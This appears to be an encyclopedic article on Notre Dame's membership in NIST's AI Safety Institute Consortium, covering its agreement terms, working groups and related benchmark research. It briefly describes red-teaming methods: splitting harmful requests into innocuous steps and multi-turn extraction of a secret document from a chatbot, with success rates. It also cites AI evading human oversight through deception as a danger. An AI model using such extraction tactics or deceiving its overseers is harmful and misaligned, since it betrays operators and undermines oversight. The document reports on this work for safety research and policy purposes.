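# Notre Dame's membership in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

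## How the consortium was formed and how Notre Dame joined

The University of Notre Dame, a Catholic research university in Indiana, was among the first members of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium, a research partnership between the US government and outside organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs the consortium. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Notre Dame was still on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026.

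Member organisations offer expertise, data, AI models or facilities to NIST, and do research with its staff and other members on how to test AI systems and make them safer.

### Why NIST took on AI safety

NIST, which develops measurements and voluntary standards, was working on AI before the consortium existed. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of their AI systems. Later that year, in the notice inviting members to the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST acknowledged that putting the framework to use required better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems. For example, a company that tries to keep its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks needs a sound test to tell how far it has succeeded.

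On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days (until late July 2024) to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing environments available. The guidelines were to include a companion to the risk framework covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and a companion to an existing framework for secure software.

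*Red-teaming*, a term from the order that recurs throughout the consortium's history, means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Testers act like adversaries, looking for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse it. They often work in a controlled environment and with the developer.

A *dual-use foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model that could pose serious security risks. The order's definition has several parts. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's order gave three examples:

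- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model with safeguards against those uses still met the definition. What counted was the capability underneath.

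NIST usually issues voluntary standards, but its red-teaming guidance was to be backed by a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 of the order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on that guidance. Until NIST had written it, companies were to report any red-teaming they had already done on listed dangers, including biological weapons and self-replicating models. An interim threshold applied the requirement to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, but the consortium continued.

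NIST formed the consortium to get help with the list. On 1 November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, the US government announced a new US AI Safety Institute, led by NIST. The next day, NIST (2023) issued a call for collaborators, describing the consortium as a core element of the institute and adding that it would "rely heavily" on industry and other interested parties to carry out the order. One reason, according to Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at the agency, was that AI was developing so quickly that approaches to safety could keep up only if NIST had close contact with the people building and using it.

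### From letter of interest to signed agreement

NIST formally invited organisations to join the consortium in a Federal Register notice of 2 November 2023. The invitation was open to any interested organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and it named universities among the collaborators NIST wanted. Applicants first submitted a letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper. The letter had to give an address and a point of contact, and describe the role the organisation would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST warned applicants to leave out proprietary information, because it would not treat anything in the letters as confidential business material.

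The notice listed 17 areas of expertise, and each member had to offer at least one. Some were technical, such as red-teaming, AI system design, explainability and AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do). Others were closer to social science: economic analysis, workforce skills, psychometrics, and "socio-technical methodologies", which study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. A university with an engineering school and a social science faculty could have offered expertise in many of these areas. NIST also expected contributions in kind, including models or data, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences.

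NIST's dates were looser than they first looked. In its call for collaborators NIST asked for letters by 2 December 2023 and planned a workshop on 17 November for organisations that wanted to know more. In the Federal Register notice, however, it promised to accept letters on an ongoing basis and said only that joint work would start no earlier than 4 December. Letters were still arriving six weeks after the December date. More than 600 had come in by 15 January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). (That page has the count starting on "November 2, 2024", a misprint for 2023.)

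NIST then selected members on a first-come, first-served basis from the organisations that had sent complete letters. It reserved the right to go back to applicants if it doubted that a letter met the project's objectives, and it told each applicant whether it had been selected. Work could begin once the letters covered all the capabilities that the project needed. Notre Dame's admission therefore implies that the university sent a complete and relevant letter in good time, but not that NIST ranked its AI research above that of organisations that missed the first group. The difference between 600 letters and 200 members also doesn't mean that NIST rejected two-thirds of applicants, since it kept applicants eligible after it had stopped taking new letters.

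The last step for an organisation that passed this stage was to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with NIST. This membership agreement is a contract for joint research, and the next section covers its terms. Organisations legally barred from signing such contracts could ask for a separate agreement, which NIST could grant at its discretion.

Some members were accepted well before the public launch. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, announced its acceptance on 12 January 2024 (HFES, 2024), three days before the date of NIST's count of letters. NIST dates the start of the consortium's work to January 2024 in its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Notre Dame gave no date for its selection or signature when it announced its membership, so 8 February 2024 is best taken as the day the membership became public.

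### The announcement of February 2024

Raimondo presented the consortium the day after her department named the US AI Safety Institute's first leaders, Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, the Department of Commerce placed the consortium under the institute and said the consortium would help with guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and the watermarking of AI-generated content. The department also described the members as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams so far, though the consortium had not yet published any results.

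NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, spoke at the same press briefing. In her prepared remarks, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, she argued for the effort on the grounds that people need to know how to measure any new technology's capabilities, limitations and effects. She also suggested that including so many outside organisations had a practical benefit, because those that help write guidance are more likely to accept it and therefore to use it.

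Notre Dame published its own announcement, *Notre Dame joins consortium to support responsible artificial intelligence* (University of Notre Dame, 2024), the same day and also put measurement first. The university promised that its researchers would help to establish the measurement techniques needed to identify risks in current AI systems, and to develop new systems that are safer and more trustworthy. Press-News, a site that redistributes press releases, carries the full text under the date 8 February. A news index on Notre Dame's AI website lists the same headline under 12 February (University of Notre Dame, 2024), and the university's *News by Brett Beasley* identifies Beasley as the writer.

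The paragraph in Notre Dame's announcement describing the members as large companies, innovative start-ups, civil society groups and professions with "deep engagement" in AI appears almost word for word in announcements by USC Viterbi (2024), the engineering school at the University of Southern California, and by Purdue University. All three universities most likely worked from material that the government had supplied. Notre Dame added the promise about measurement and the statements of two people.

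Jeffrey Rhoads, the university's vice president for research and a professor of aerospace and mechanical engineering, argued that nobody can manage AI risks without first measuring and understanding them, and that neither technologists nor government agencies could do this alone. He also tied membership to Notre Dame's religious and civic mission, saying researchers would have "a place at the table" where they could pursue discoveries that serve the common good.

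The other was Nitesh Chawla, a computer scientist who directs Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute for Data and Society. Chawla expected the consortium to focus especially on dual-use foundation models, which he described as advanced AI systems that people use for many purposes. His description is as broad as the executive order's definition but leaves out the part about danger. He argued that better evaluation would give researchers a deeper understanding of what a system can do, including its benefits and risks, and that they could then offer guidance to the companies building such systems.

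Notre Dame named no project, budget, team or timetable in the announcement, which is not surprising for a press release on launch day. The promise about measurement therefore gives a direction but no specific result to check later work against.

In an interview for *Notre Dame joins consortium to develop safe artificial intelligence*, an article in the student newspaper The Observer, Chawla said that developers and users of AI are often not in the same room, and that he believed the consortium was trying to create a space where they could talk. He also pointed to the lack of industry standards, saying, "We often feel like we are building the plane as we are flying it." He called himself "super optimistic" about the technology but wanted guardrails and ways to monitor AI tools once they were in use. By then, members of his team had attended a consortium meeting on red-teaming. The article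 mistakenly says that the "U.S. Chamber of Commerce", a private business lobby, announced the consortium. The announcement came from the Department of Commerce.

### Notre Dame's entry on the first member list

NIST published the names of the first members as an alphabetical list, without the expertise that each had offered. Notre Dame appears under its legal name, "University Of Notre Dame Du Lac". Five other entries are marked "Provisional Member", among them Stability AI, Thomson Reuters and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade union body. NIST did not explain the label on the list, but it may mean that those organisations had not yet finished their paperwork. Notre Dame's entry does not have the label, so the university was probably a full member from the start.

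The list includes about 35 universities and colleges. Indiana University and Purdue joined at the same time as Notre Dame, and Inside Indiana Business reported the three together. Some universities are listed as a whole and others by unit, which matters for tracing who did what. Notre Dame, Indiana, Cornell and Princeton are listed as whole universities, while Purdue is listed only through its Governance and Responsible AI Lab. Stanford's entry names three units, and the University at Buffalo has separate entries for two research centres.

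Purdue University presented its membership as belonging to its GRAIL laboratory in *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*. Two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, had started the lab in 2022 to study AI policy, ethics and governance, so a reader knows roughly which people and what kind of research Purdue was bringing. Notre Dame's entry covers every college and institute on its campus without singling any out. Chawla's part in Notre Dame's announcement suggests a role for the Lucy Family Institute, but the university did not say there that the institute held the membership or would do the work. The membership agreement does name the people taking part.

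## What members agree to and what the working groups do

Notre Dame's signed agreement with NIST does not appear to be public, but NIST's December 2023 template is, and the university's terms probably match it closely. Tabassi and Taylor, in *A USAISI Workshop*, told prospective members that "everyone signs the same one". Notre Dame's copy would differ mainly in naming the university's own people.

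The document is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory that signs one can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it can't give money to a non-federal partner. The partner can contribute any of those things as well as money. NIST offers members no funding because the law doesn't allow it under this kind of agreement.

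### What a member contributes

Under the template, each member pays $1,000 a year and has to contribute intellectual work. Members may also contribute data, AI models and meeting space. The fee is probably a small part of a university's cost, since the university also has to pay for participants' time.

The member names a principal investigator, who is responsible for its part of the research, and a project team. In guidance from July 2026, NIST explained that the member must name everyone who helps with the research, including people who help only informally or temporarily and those who never deal with NIST or another member. The member needs an amendment to its agreement to add someone.

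Teams vary a lot in size. Ohio State University's *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security* lists Mike Rayo, an associate professor of engineering, as principal investigator, along with ten other investigators who serve on working groups. Seven of the ten are engineers, and the others come from medicine, law and public affairs. The University of South Dakota's *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* names one person, KC Santosh, who chairs the computer science department. South Dakota planned to use its own AI models, risk assessment tools and proprietary algorithms.

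Some universities also offered facilities. Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, reported that the University at Albany would offer supercomputing and the experience of its Center for Advanced Red Teaming, which had run exercises on four continents since 2019. Albany also listed four broad areas of work, such as making testing environments available, but these follow the wording of NIST's workshop slides almost exactly, so the red-teaming centre is much better evidence of what Albany could add. All these announcements describe plans, though, and a university might deliver little of what it announced.

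### How the five working groups took shape

From 2024 the consortium divided its technical work among five working groups. Members tell NIST which groups they prefer, but NIST decides the assignments. It expects each member to join at least one group, and many joined more. Santosh was to work in every group except capability evaluations. White, Malaika and colleagues reported that people from LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body that supports open-source AI, had joined all five.

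At the workshop for prospective members, NIST staff initially proposed four groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. The final structure moved red-teaming from the evaluation group into its own group, added a group on safety and security, and dropped the one on society and technology. The society group would have worked on standards and on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice. At least the second task fits within the final group on generative AI risk management, but the study of how people understand and use AI no longer had its own group.

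The groups' subjects closely follow the tasks that President Biden's executive order gave NIST, many of which were due less than six months after the consortium's public launch. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, described the groups as the means to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order.

Working Group 1 covers risk management for generative AI. Its central task was to help with the generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework. Generative AI brings some risks of its own. For example, a chatbot that summarises a hospital's patient notes may invent a symptom, a problem that hardly arises with older software that only sorts records.

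Working Group 2 deals with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has produced or altered. The group looks at ways to authenticate content, label it and detect it, including deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. These methods work at different points. A developer can add a watermark, a hidden signal, when its system makes an image. Someone who comes across an image with no watermark needs a detector that looks for other traces of AI. (White and colleagues called this group "Synthetic Data", but that term usually means artificial data made for training or testing AI, which is a different subject.)

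Working Group 3, on capability evaluations, was to help develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different testers can compare their results. The group's work also includes test environments, where researchers can run a system without exposing real people or networks to it. NIST's early plan for the group covered testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards.

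Working Group 4 covers red-teaming. Its job was to help write guidelines for developers, particularly those building dual-use foundation models, to follow when they test their own systems. The work overlaps with capability evaluation, but the two test different things. An evaluator might give a model 200 pieces of faulty software and count the security holes it finds. A red-teamer might take a chatbot that refuses to attack software and try to talk it into doing so, perhaps by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps. A model could find few of the holes and still be talked into an attack, or find many and keep refusing.

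Working Group 5, on safety and security, covers guidelines for managing the dangers of dual-use foundation models. Some dangers come from people who misuse a model, and others from weaknesses in how developers build and protect it, which the secure software companion was to address. This group, at least, split into smaller teams. *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1* lists Schuett as a member of the group's Task Force 5.1. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research nonprofit in Oxford that belonged to the consortium.

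### How much the groups shaped NIST's guidance

NIST published guidance on several of these subjects, but it is hard to tell how much the groups contributed. According to Tabassi's timeline, NIST released drafts of the generative AI companion, the secure software companion and the synthetic content report for public comment in April 2024. NIST had announced the members only in February, and a public working group on generative AI had been running since June 2023. The new groups therefore had little time to influence the first drafts, though they could have contributed more to later versions. NIST published the final synthetic content report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), in November.

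The clearest evidence concerns NIST's guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, a subject that falls within Working Group 5. After the US AI Safety Institute released a first draft in July 2024, Schuett, a member of that working group, submitted comments for GovAI through the public consultation. So even an organisation with someone in the relevant group found the public route useful. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the trade association SIIA, urged the institute to use the consortium's expertise to "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft" before finalising it. Their request suggests they thought the institute was not yet making full use of its members.

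The institute published a second draft in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits improvements to feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society during the first comment period. Some of them may have worked for consortium members, but anyone could comment.

### Who can see and use the results

Members share their results with NIST but must not share them with outsiders until NIST has published the consortium's collective results. Members have 30 days to review the material before NIST publishes it. After publication, a member may publish its own results if it cites the consortium.

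This is slightly at odds with NIST's promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The work does eventually become public, but NIST controls when. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because similar results from several laboratories are better evidence than a single team's result, and members may catch each other's mistakes. The delay hurts academics more than most, since they depend on publications for jobs and grants. A doctoral student who needs a paper this year might be better off choosing a project outside the consortium.

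Confidentiality also has an exception for the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies. Once a university gives results to NIST, the agency could have to release them even if the university is still withholding them. The U.S. Code bars disclosure of trade secrets and of confidential commercial or financial information that a laboratory obtains from an outside partner. This would often protect a company's unreleased product data, but it might not protect a university's records of failed chatbot tests.

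The template puts inventions made in the consortium's work into the public domain, so anyone can use them without a licence. This is unusual for an agreement of its type. Under the statute, an outside partner can normally keep title to an invention that its own employee makes alone, in return for letting the government use it. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, the partner normally has the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field.

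The purpose of NIST's consortia helps to explain why. Tabassi and Taylor presented them as a way to work on "pre-competitive" problems, which rival organisations share and can solve together before they compete on products. One example they gave was the Genome in a Bottle consortium, which provides characterised human genomes for laboratories to check their methods against. A reference genome is useful because everyone can use the same one. The same is true of a red-teaming method, which a patent could keep other laboratories from adopting. The arrangement may put off a company with a promising invention, but it probably matters less to a university team that mostly wants others to use and cite its work.

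The agreement also excludes tests of specific models that raise national security concerns, but it leaves room for research on general methods. This exclusion fits how the US AI Safety Institute divided its work in June 2024, when its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented plans for the government to test the most advanced models directly. According to the slides that Kelly and Tabassi used, that testing would start with capabilities that could threaten national security. A consortium of more than 280 organisations would have been poorly suited to handling such findings.

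The template also contains approved wording that members can use to describe their participation publicly. NIST tightened its rules on public statements in 2026.

### A hypothetical example: one team's red-teaming data

In a hypothetical example, a university signs the agreement on 15 January 2024. It names a computer science professor as principal investigator and puts three doctoral students on the project team. It asks to join the red-teaming group, and NIST agrees.

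In September 2024 the students tested an openly available chatbot that had instructions to keep a document secret. They made 1,000 attempts to get it to reveal the contents with a single message, and 80 (8%) succeeded. In another 1,000 attempts they spread the request over several messages, and 240 (24%) succeeded. Testing only with single messages would therefore have understated the chatbot's vulnerability to the longer approach by a factor of three.

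In October, the team gives NIST its prompts, the chatbot's answers and the success rates. The team can't present the findings at a conference that December or post the data online, because NIST has not yet published the collective results. If a journalist requested the data in November under freedom-of-information law, NIST would have to decide whether it could lawfully refuse.

NIST combines the data with results from other members, who have tried similar attacks on other chatbots. It sends the members a draft on 3 March 2025, and their 30-day review ends on 2 April. During the review, the professor points out that two laboratories counted a partly revealed document in different ways. NIST corrects the comparison and publishes the collective results in June. The team can now submit its own paper, citing the consortium, nine months after it ran the tests. The review took one of those months,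 and most of the delay came from waiting for NIST to gather and publish everyone's work.

Suppose one student had also written a program that splits up requests automatically. If the program counted as an invention under the agreement, it would go into the public domain and the university couldn't sell exclusive rights to it. If the team wanted to test whether a particular company's newest model would help someone build a biological weapon, the national security exclusion would probably apply. The team could still work on better ways to count successful attacks.

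The agreement ends on 15 January 2029, five years after Notre Dame signed it. If the fee is due at the start of each year of membership, the university pays $5,000 in five payments from January 2024 to January 2028, including $2,000 by the time the collective results come out. Salaries, student stipends and computing are extra, and under the agreement NIST cannot pay for them.

### What the consortium reported in December 2024

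Members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. By then the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, and was closed to new ones. Members reviewed the first year's work, discussed research priorities for 2025 and presented progress in three areas.

The most concrete output was a voluntary reporting template, based on NIST's companion to its risk framework. It gives organisations a common form for sharing how they manage the risks of generative AI, which makes their accounts easier to compare, but a company with poor results can choose not to report.

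Members also presented research on how to evaluate whether foundation models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Their takeaways covered capability assessment, threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how) and evaluation methods. These questions depend on each other, because a model that answers difficult biology questions correctly may still add little danger if its user lacks the materials or laboratory skills to act on the answers. NIST described this work as identifying ways to improve the science, so it was still some way from a test that developers could run.

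The remaining presentations covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, including safeguards for models that companies offer as an online service. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and block an abusive user, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the model. Members assessed the difficulties and suggested next steps. NIST's account of the meeting credited the work to consortium members without naming the organisations.

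## Who took part from Notre Dame and what they are known to have done

Jeffrey Rhoads, who spoke as vice president for research, and Nitesh Chawla are the only people at Notre Dame publicly linked to the consortium by name. Notre Dame does not appear to have publicly named its principal investigator or project team, or said which working groups its researchers joined. Chawla may have been the principal investigator, since he directed the Lucy Family Institute and talked to the press about the research, but he could also have been speaking as director about a partnership that someone else ran.

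### The red-teaming meeting and the planned event

The best evidence that anyone from Notre Dame took part in consortium activities is Chawla's March 2024 interview with The Observer. According to the newspaper, members of his team had recently attended a meeting on red-teaming, and he planned to host an event at Notre Dame in the following months. The article doesn't say who went, who organised the meeting or what they did there. It was probably a consortium meeting, because the article mentions it just after reporting that the consortium had begun to hold meetings.

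A workshop on red-teaming generative AI, held by Carnegie Mellon University in late February 2024, also fits the timing. The university described it in *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*. Elham Tabassi of NIST spoke there about the agency's duties under President Biden's executive order. However, two of Carnegie Mellon's own research groups organised the workshop. The university's white paper that followed, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), names no speaker from Notre Dame and has no list of attendees. Chawla's team could have been in the audience or at a different meeting.

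There seems to be no public account of the event that Chawla planned. The Lucy Family Institute held or advertised several events that spring, but did not describe any of them as a consortium event. It held a forum on the responsible use of AI in healthcare on 11 and 12 April, described in Lucy Family Institute's *At Health Equity Data Forum* (2024). Its April newsletter, *Visit by Fr. Paolo Benanti, AI advisor to Pope Francis* (2024), advertised a hackathon on the financial return from AI ethics, a talk on AI governance, and a lecture on 24 April by Hoda Heidari on fairness and accountability in machine learning. Heidari had helped to organise the Carnegie Mellon workshop.

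In October 2025, the institute hosted a three-day conference on responsible AI, which is a closer match in subject to the planned event. The agenda in the Lucy Family Institute's *R.I.S.E. AI Conference Event Program* (2025) includes a session called "AI for Safety & Safety of AI", but it doesn't mention NIST or the consortium. The conference also took place 19 months after Chawla's interview. The planned event may never have taken place, or it may have been a private meeting.

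Later references to the membership are scarce and add little. *Visit by Fr. Paolo Benanti, AI advisor to Pope Francis* (Grashorn, 2024), a university article from April 2024, mentions it in one sentence, which repeats the purpose stated in February and describes no activity. Chawla's biography on the Lucy Family Institute website does not list the consortium among his affiliations. This is weak evidence that he had no role in it, because the biography also omits the AI Alliance, an industry-led group that Notre Dame joined in 2023 and has publicised several times.

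### BenchmarkCards and the AI Trust and Reliability Lab

Notre Dame researchers published work on AI evaluation while the university was a member. The most relevant example is *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a standard form for documenting the benchmarks used to test language models. Anna Sokol was a doctoral student at Notre Dame, and Chawla was one of her six co-authors, three of whom worked at IBM Research.

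Benchmarks with similar labels can measure quite different things, and Sokol and colleagues wanted to solve that problem. They listed about ten benchmarks that relate to bias. Some test how a model handles gendered pronouns, one covers bias against LGBTQ+ people, and another measures stereotypes across several groups. Details of how each one works may be scattered across a research paper, a code repository and a website. A developer who picks the wrong benchmark could get a good score and mistakenly conclude that a model is safe.

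A BenchmarkCard organizes this information into 30 fields in six parts. The examples below come from the card for BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

| Part of the card | Fields | Example from the BBQ card |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark details | Name, overview, data type, domains, languages, similar benchmarks, resources | Tests how consistently a model's answers reflect social biases |
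| Purpose and users | Goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses | Covers only certain kinds of bias, and US English |
| Data | Source, size, format, annotation | 58,492 examples, built from hand-written templates |
| Methodology | Methods, metrics, calculation, interpretation, baseline results, validation | Accuracy and a bias score; a higher bias score is worse |
| Targeted risks | Risk categories, AI Risk Atlas entry, demographic analysis, potential harm | The model may perpetuate harmful stereotypes |
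| Ethical and legal considerations | Privacy, data licensing, consent, compliance with regulations | Synthetic data, with no personal information |

Authors can skip fields that don't apply. A benchmark for arithmetic, for instance, may have no targeted risks.

Sokol and colleagues compared BBQ with RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model continues the beginnings of 100,000 sentences with toxic text. A social media company that wants to reduce offensive output would choose RealToxicityPrompts, and a researcher checking a question-answering system for bias would choose BBQ. According to its card, RealToxicityPrompts scores depend heavily on an automated toxicity detector, which can misclassify text.

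To test the form, the team had a language model, GPT-4o mini, draft cards for 100 benchmarks from their published papers. Sokol and colleagues then interviewed ten people with experience evaluating AI models: six doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a sales engineer. Each described how they usually chose a benchmark and then read a sample card. They liked the short, consistent format, and several singled out the sections on methodology and validation. More than half wanted sample questions and answers from the benchmark, and direct comparisons with similar ones. The form has a field for listing similar benchmarks but none for comparing them.

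The team also emailed the benchmarks' creators and received 25 responses. Ten respondents found the draft card correct or in need of only minor clarification. Sokol and colleagues concluded that the benchmark authors "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy, which is a generous description of 10 out of 25 responses. Common corrections concerned dataset sizes, web links and descriptions of methods, and some authors thought the listed risks did not apply to their benchmark. Many of these mistakes probably came from the language model that filled in the cards, so they are weak evidence against the form itself.

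The interviews are better evidence about the form, but they show only that ten people found it useful. A stronger test would have compared the benchmarks chosen by a group given the cards with those chosen by a group given the usual papers and websites.

IBM has since built BenchmarkCards into Risk Atlas Nexus, its open-source toolkit for managing the risks of foundation models. In an undated Lucy Family Institute article, *University of Notre Dame and IBM Research build tools for AI governance*, Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research called BenchmarkCards "an integral part of our ontology", meaning the toolkit's scheme for classifying risks and connecting them to resources. The card's risk section already used the vocabulary of IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks, so a developer worried about a particular risk could look for benchmarks that test for it. When the team mapped more than 130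 benchmarks to several such catalogues, it found many for bias but few for risks such as AI's effect on jobs.

Filling in 30 fields by hand is slow, and IBM researchers have tried to automate it. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects a benchmark's paper and online records, has a language model write the card, and uses Risk Atlas Nexus to suggest risks. The system then splits the card into single statements and scores each from 0 to 1 against the source material. A score near 1 means the sources support the statement, a score near 0 means they contradict it, and a score around 0.5 means they are inconclusive. Low-scoring statements go back to the model or to a person for correction.

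This check can miss important omissions. Hofmann and colleagues pointed out that a card listing only Portuguese would pass even if the benchmark were mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions in Portuguese. They gave no figures for how accurate the finished cards are.

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab supported BenchmarkCards, according to the Lucy Family Institute. BenchmarkCards covers a subject close to that of the consortium's group on capability evaluations. It also bears on a question Chawla raised with The Observer about AI tools: "How do we measure these things?"

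Even so, BenchmarkCards was probably not consortium work. It cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but not the consortium, which the membership agreement would have required it to cite if it reported consortium results. Sokol and colleagues also put their cards in a public repository and invited anyone to contribute, which the agreement's confidentiality rule would probably have prevented.

The AI Trust and Reliability Lab is further from the consortium's subjects. It is part of the Lucy Family Institute (2024), which launched it in about November 2024. Its director, Adam Czajka, is a computer scientist who specialises in biometrics. He has worked on iris recognition and on detecting "presentation attacks", in which someone tries to fool a scanner, for example by holding up a photograph of another person's eye. Like red-teaming, this means thinking as an attacker would, but the target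 is usually an identity check rather than a general-purpose AI model. The institute named no outside funder and did not mention the consortium when it announced the lab.

### What other universities disclosed

Several other universities said more about who would take part. The University of South Dakota named its principal investigator, KC Santosh, and his four working groups. The University of South Carolina listed Biplav Srivastava as principal investigator along with seven colleagues, five also in engineering, one in journalism and one in law. At Albany, Nolan identified Brandon Behlendorf, director of the university's red-teaming centre, and quoted him on what it could offer.

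Rice University disclosed less, but still more than Notre Dame. Hsia (2024) reported in the student newspaper article *Rice joins new federal AI Safety Institute Consortium* that the Ken Kennedy Institute was leading Rice's participation. The institute's director, Lydia Kavraki, expected about ten of its members to be involved. Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist taking part, said AI needed rules that would neither stifle innovation nor leave it as "the Wild West".

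These universities chose to publish details, so they are not a fair sample. Others on the first member list may have published as little as Notre Dame did.

Carnegie Mellon published something more substantial after its workshop, a white paper in which Heidari presented her group's review of public reports on six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. The testers included subject experts, members of the public and other language models. Some organisations ran one round of tests and others ran several. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour, which may encourage testers to look for whatever is easiest to find. The reports often left out what the developer did about the problems.

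Heidari proposed that guidelines should require organisations to decide, before they start, which version of a system they are testing, what kind of attacker they have in mind and what would count as success. They should then record how much access, time and computing power the testers had, and decide who may see and check the findings. Without these details, two companies could both say they had red-teamed a chatbot even if one had spent an afternoon on it and the other six months.

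Carnegie Mellon presented the workshop as its own contribution to NIST's work rather than as a consortium project. The white paper came out the following month, so a university could publish quickly on the consortium's subjects as long as it didn't use confidential results. Notre Dame could have done the same after Chawla's event, if that event took place.

### Two explanations for Notre Dame's thin record

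The consortium's publication rules could explain why Notre Dame has published no results. Its researchers may have run tests or commented on drafts that they could not yet discuss. NIST also tends not to credit individual members, as in its account of the December 2024 meeting, so a university could have done a good deal of work without any public record of it.

But the rules don't explain the missing names. South Dakota and South Carolina named their investigators, and they probably signed the same agreement. The rules would also have let Notre Dame report that it had hosted an event, as long as it left out confidential results. NIST didn't tighten its rules on public statements until 2026, so that change can't explain the previous two years of silence.

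The other explanation is that Notre Dame did little after it joined. This would account for the lack of papers and of news about the planned event. It also fits the Lucy Family Institute article on BenchmarkCards, which mentions the AI Alliance but not the consortium, even though better testing of AI was the main reason Notre Dame gave for joining the consortium. However, the article was about joint work with IBM, one of the alliance's leaders, so the institute had an obvious reason to mention the alliance.

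Low activity doesn't fully explain the missing name either. Members of Chawla's team went to a red-teaming meeting within weeks of the public launch, which suggests at least some early interest, and even an inactive member has to name a principal investigator. The missing name therefore reflects what Notre Dame chose to publicise more than how much work it did. The university's continued place on the member list doesn't show how active it was, since a large institution could easily keep paying the small annual fee for a membership it hardly used.

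All of this is consistent with some early involvement followed by little publicity, but also with several years of unpublicized work on NIST's drafts. Records that could help show which is correct include the agreement, which names the project team, and the working groups' attendance lists.

### New leaders in 2026

The University of Notre Dame (2026) announced on 30 June that it had appointed Ahmed Abbasi, a professor of information technology, analytics and operations, as the new director of the Lucy Family Institute. He also became a deputy director of the university's Data, AI, and Computing Initiative, which coordinates research and teaching in those fields across the campus.

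Chawla directs the initiative and keeps the title of founding director of the institute. The initiative now includes the institute, according to *Notre Dame launches Data, AI, and Computing Initiative* on the university's staff news site, NDWorks, so he still oversees the unit most closely associated with the consortium. Rhoads sits with him on the initiative's executive committee, and Czajka's lab is one of its "labs in residence", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Core Team* page. The initiative's working groups, on subjects such as health and the digital humanities, are separate from the consortium's.

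Notre Dame has not said whether responsibility for the consortium moved with Chawla, passed to Abbasi or belonged to someone else all along.

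## How the consortium changed in 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order, which contained the list of tasks that had shaped the consortium's five working groups. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which NIST later cited when it reorganised the consortium. According to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it "hinders AI innovation".

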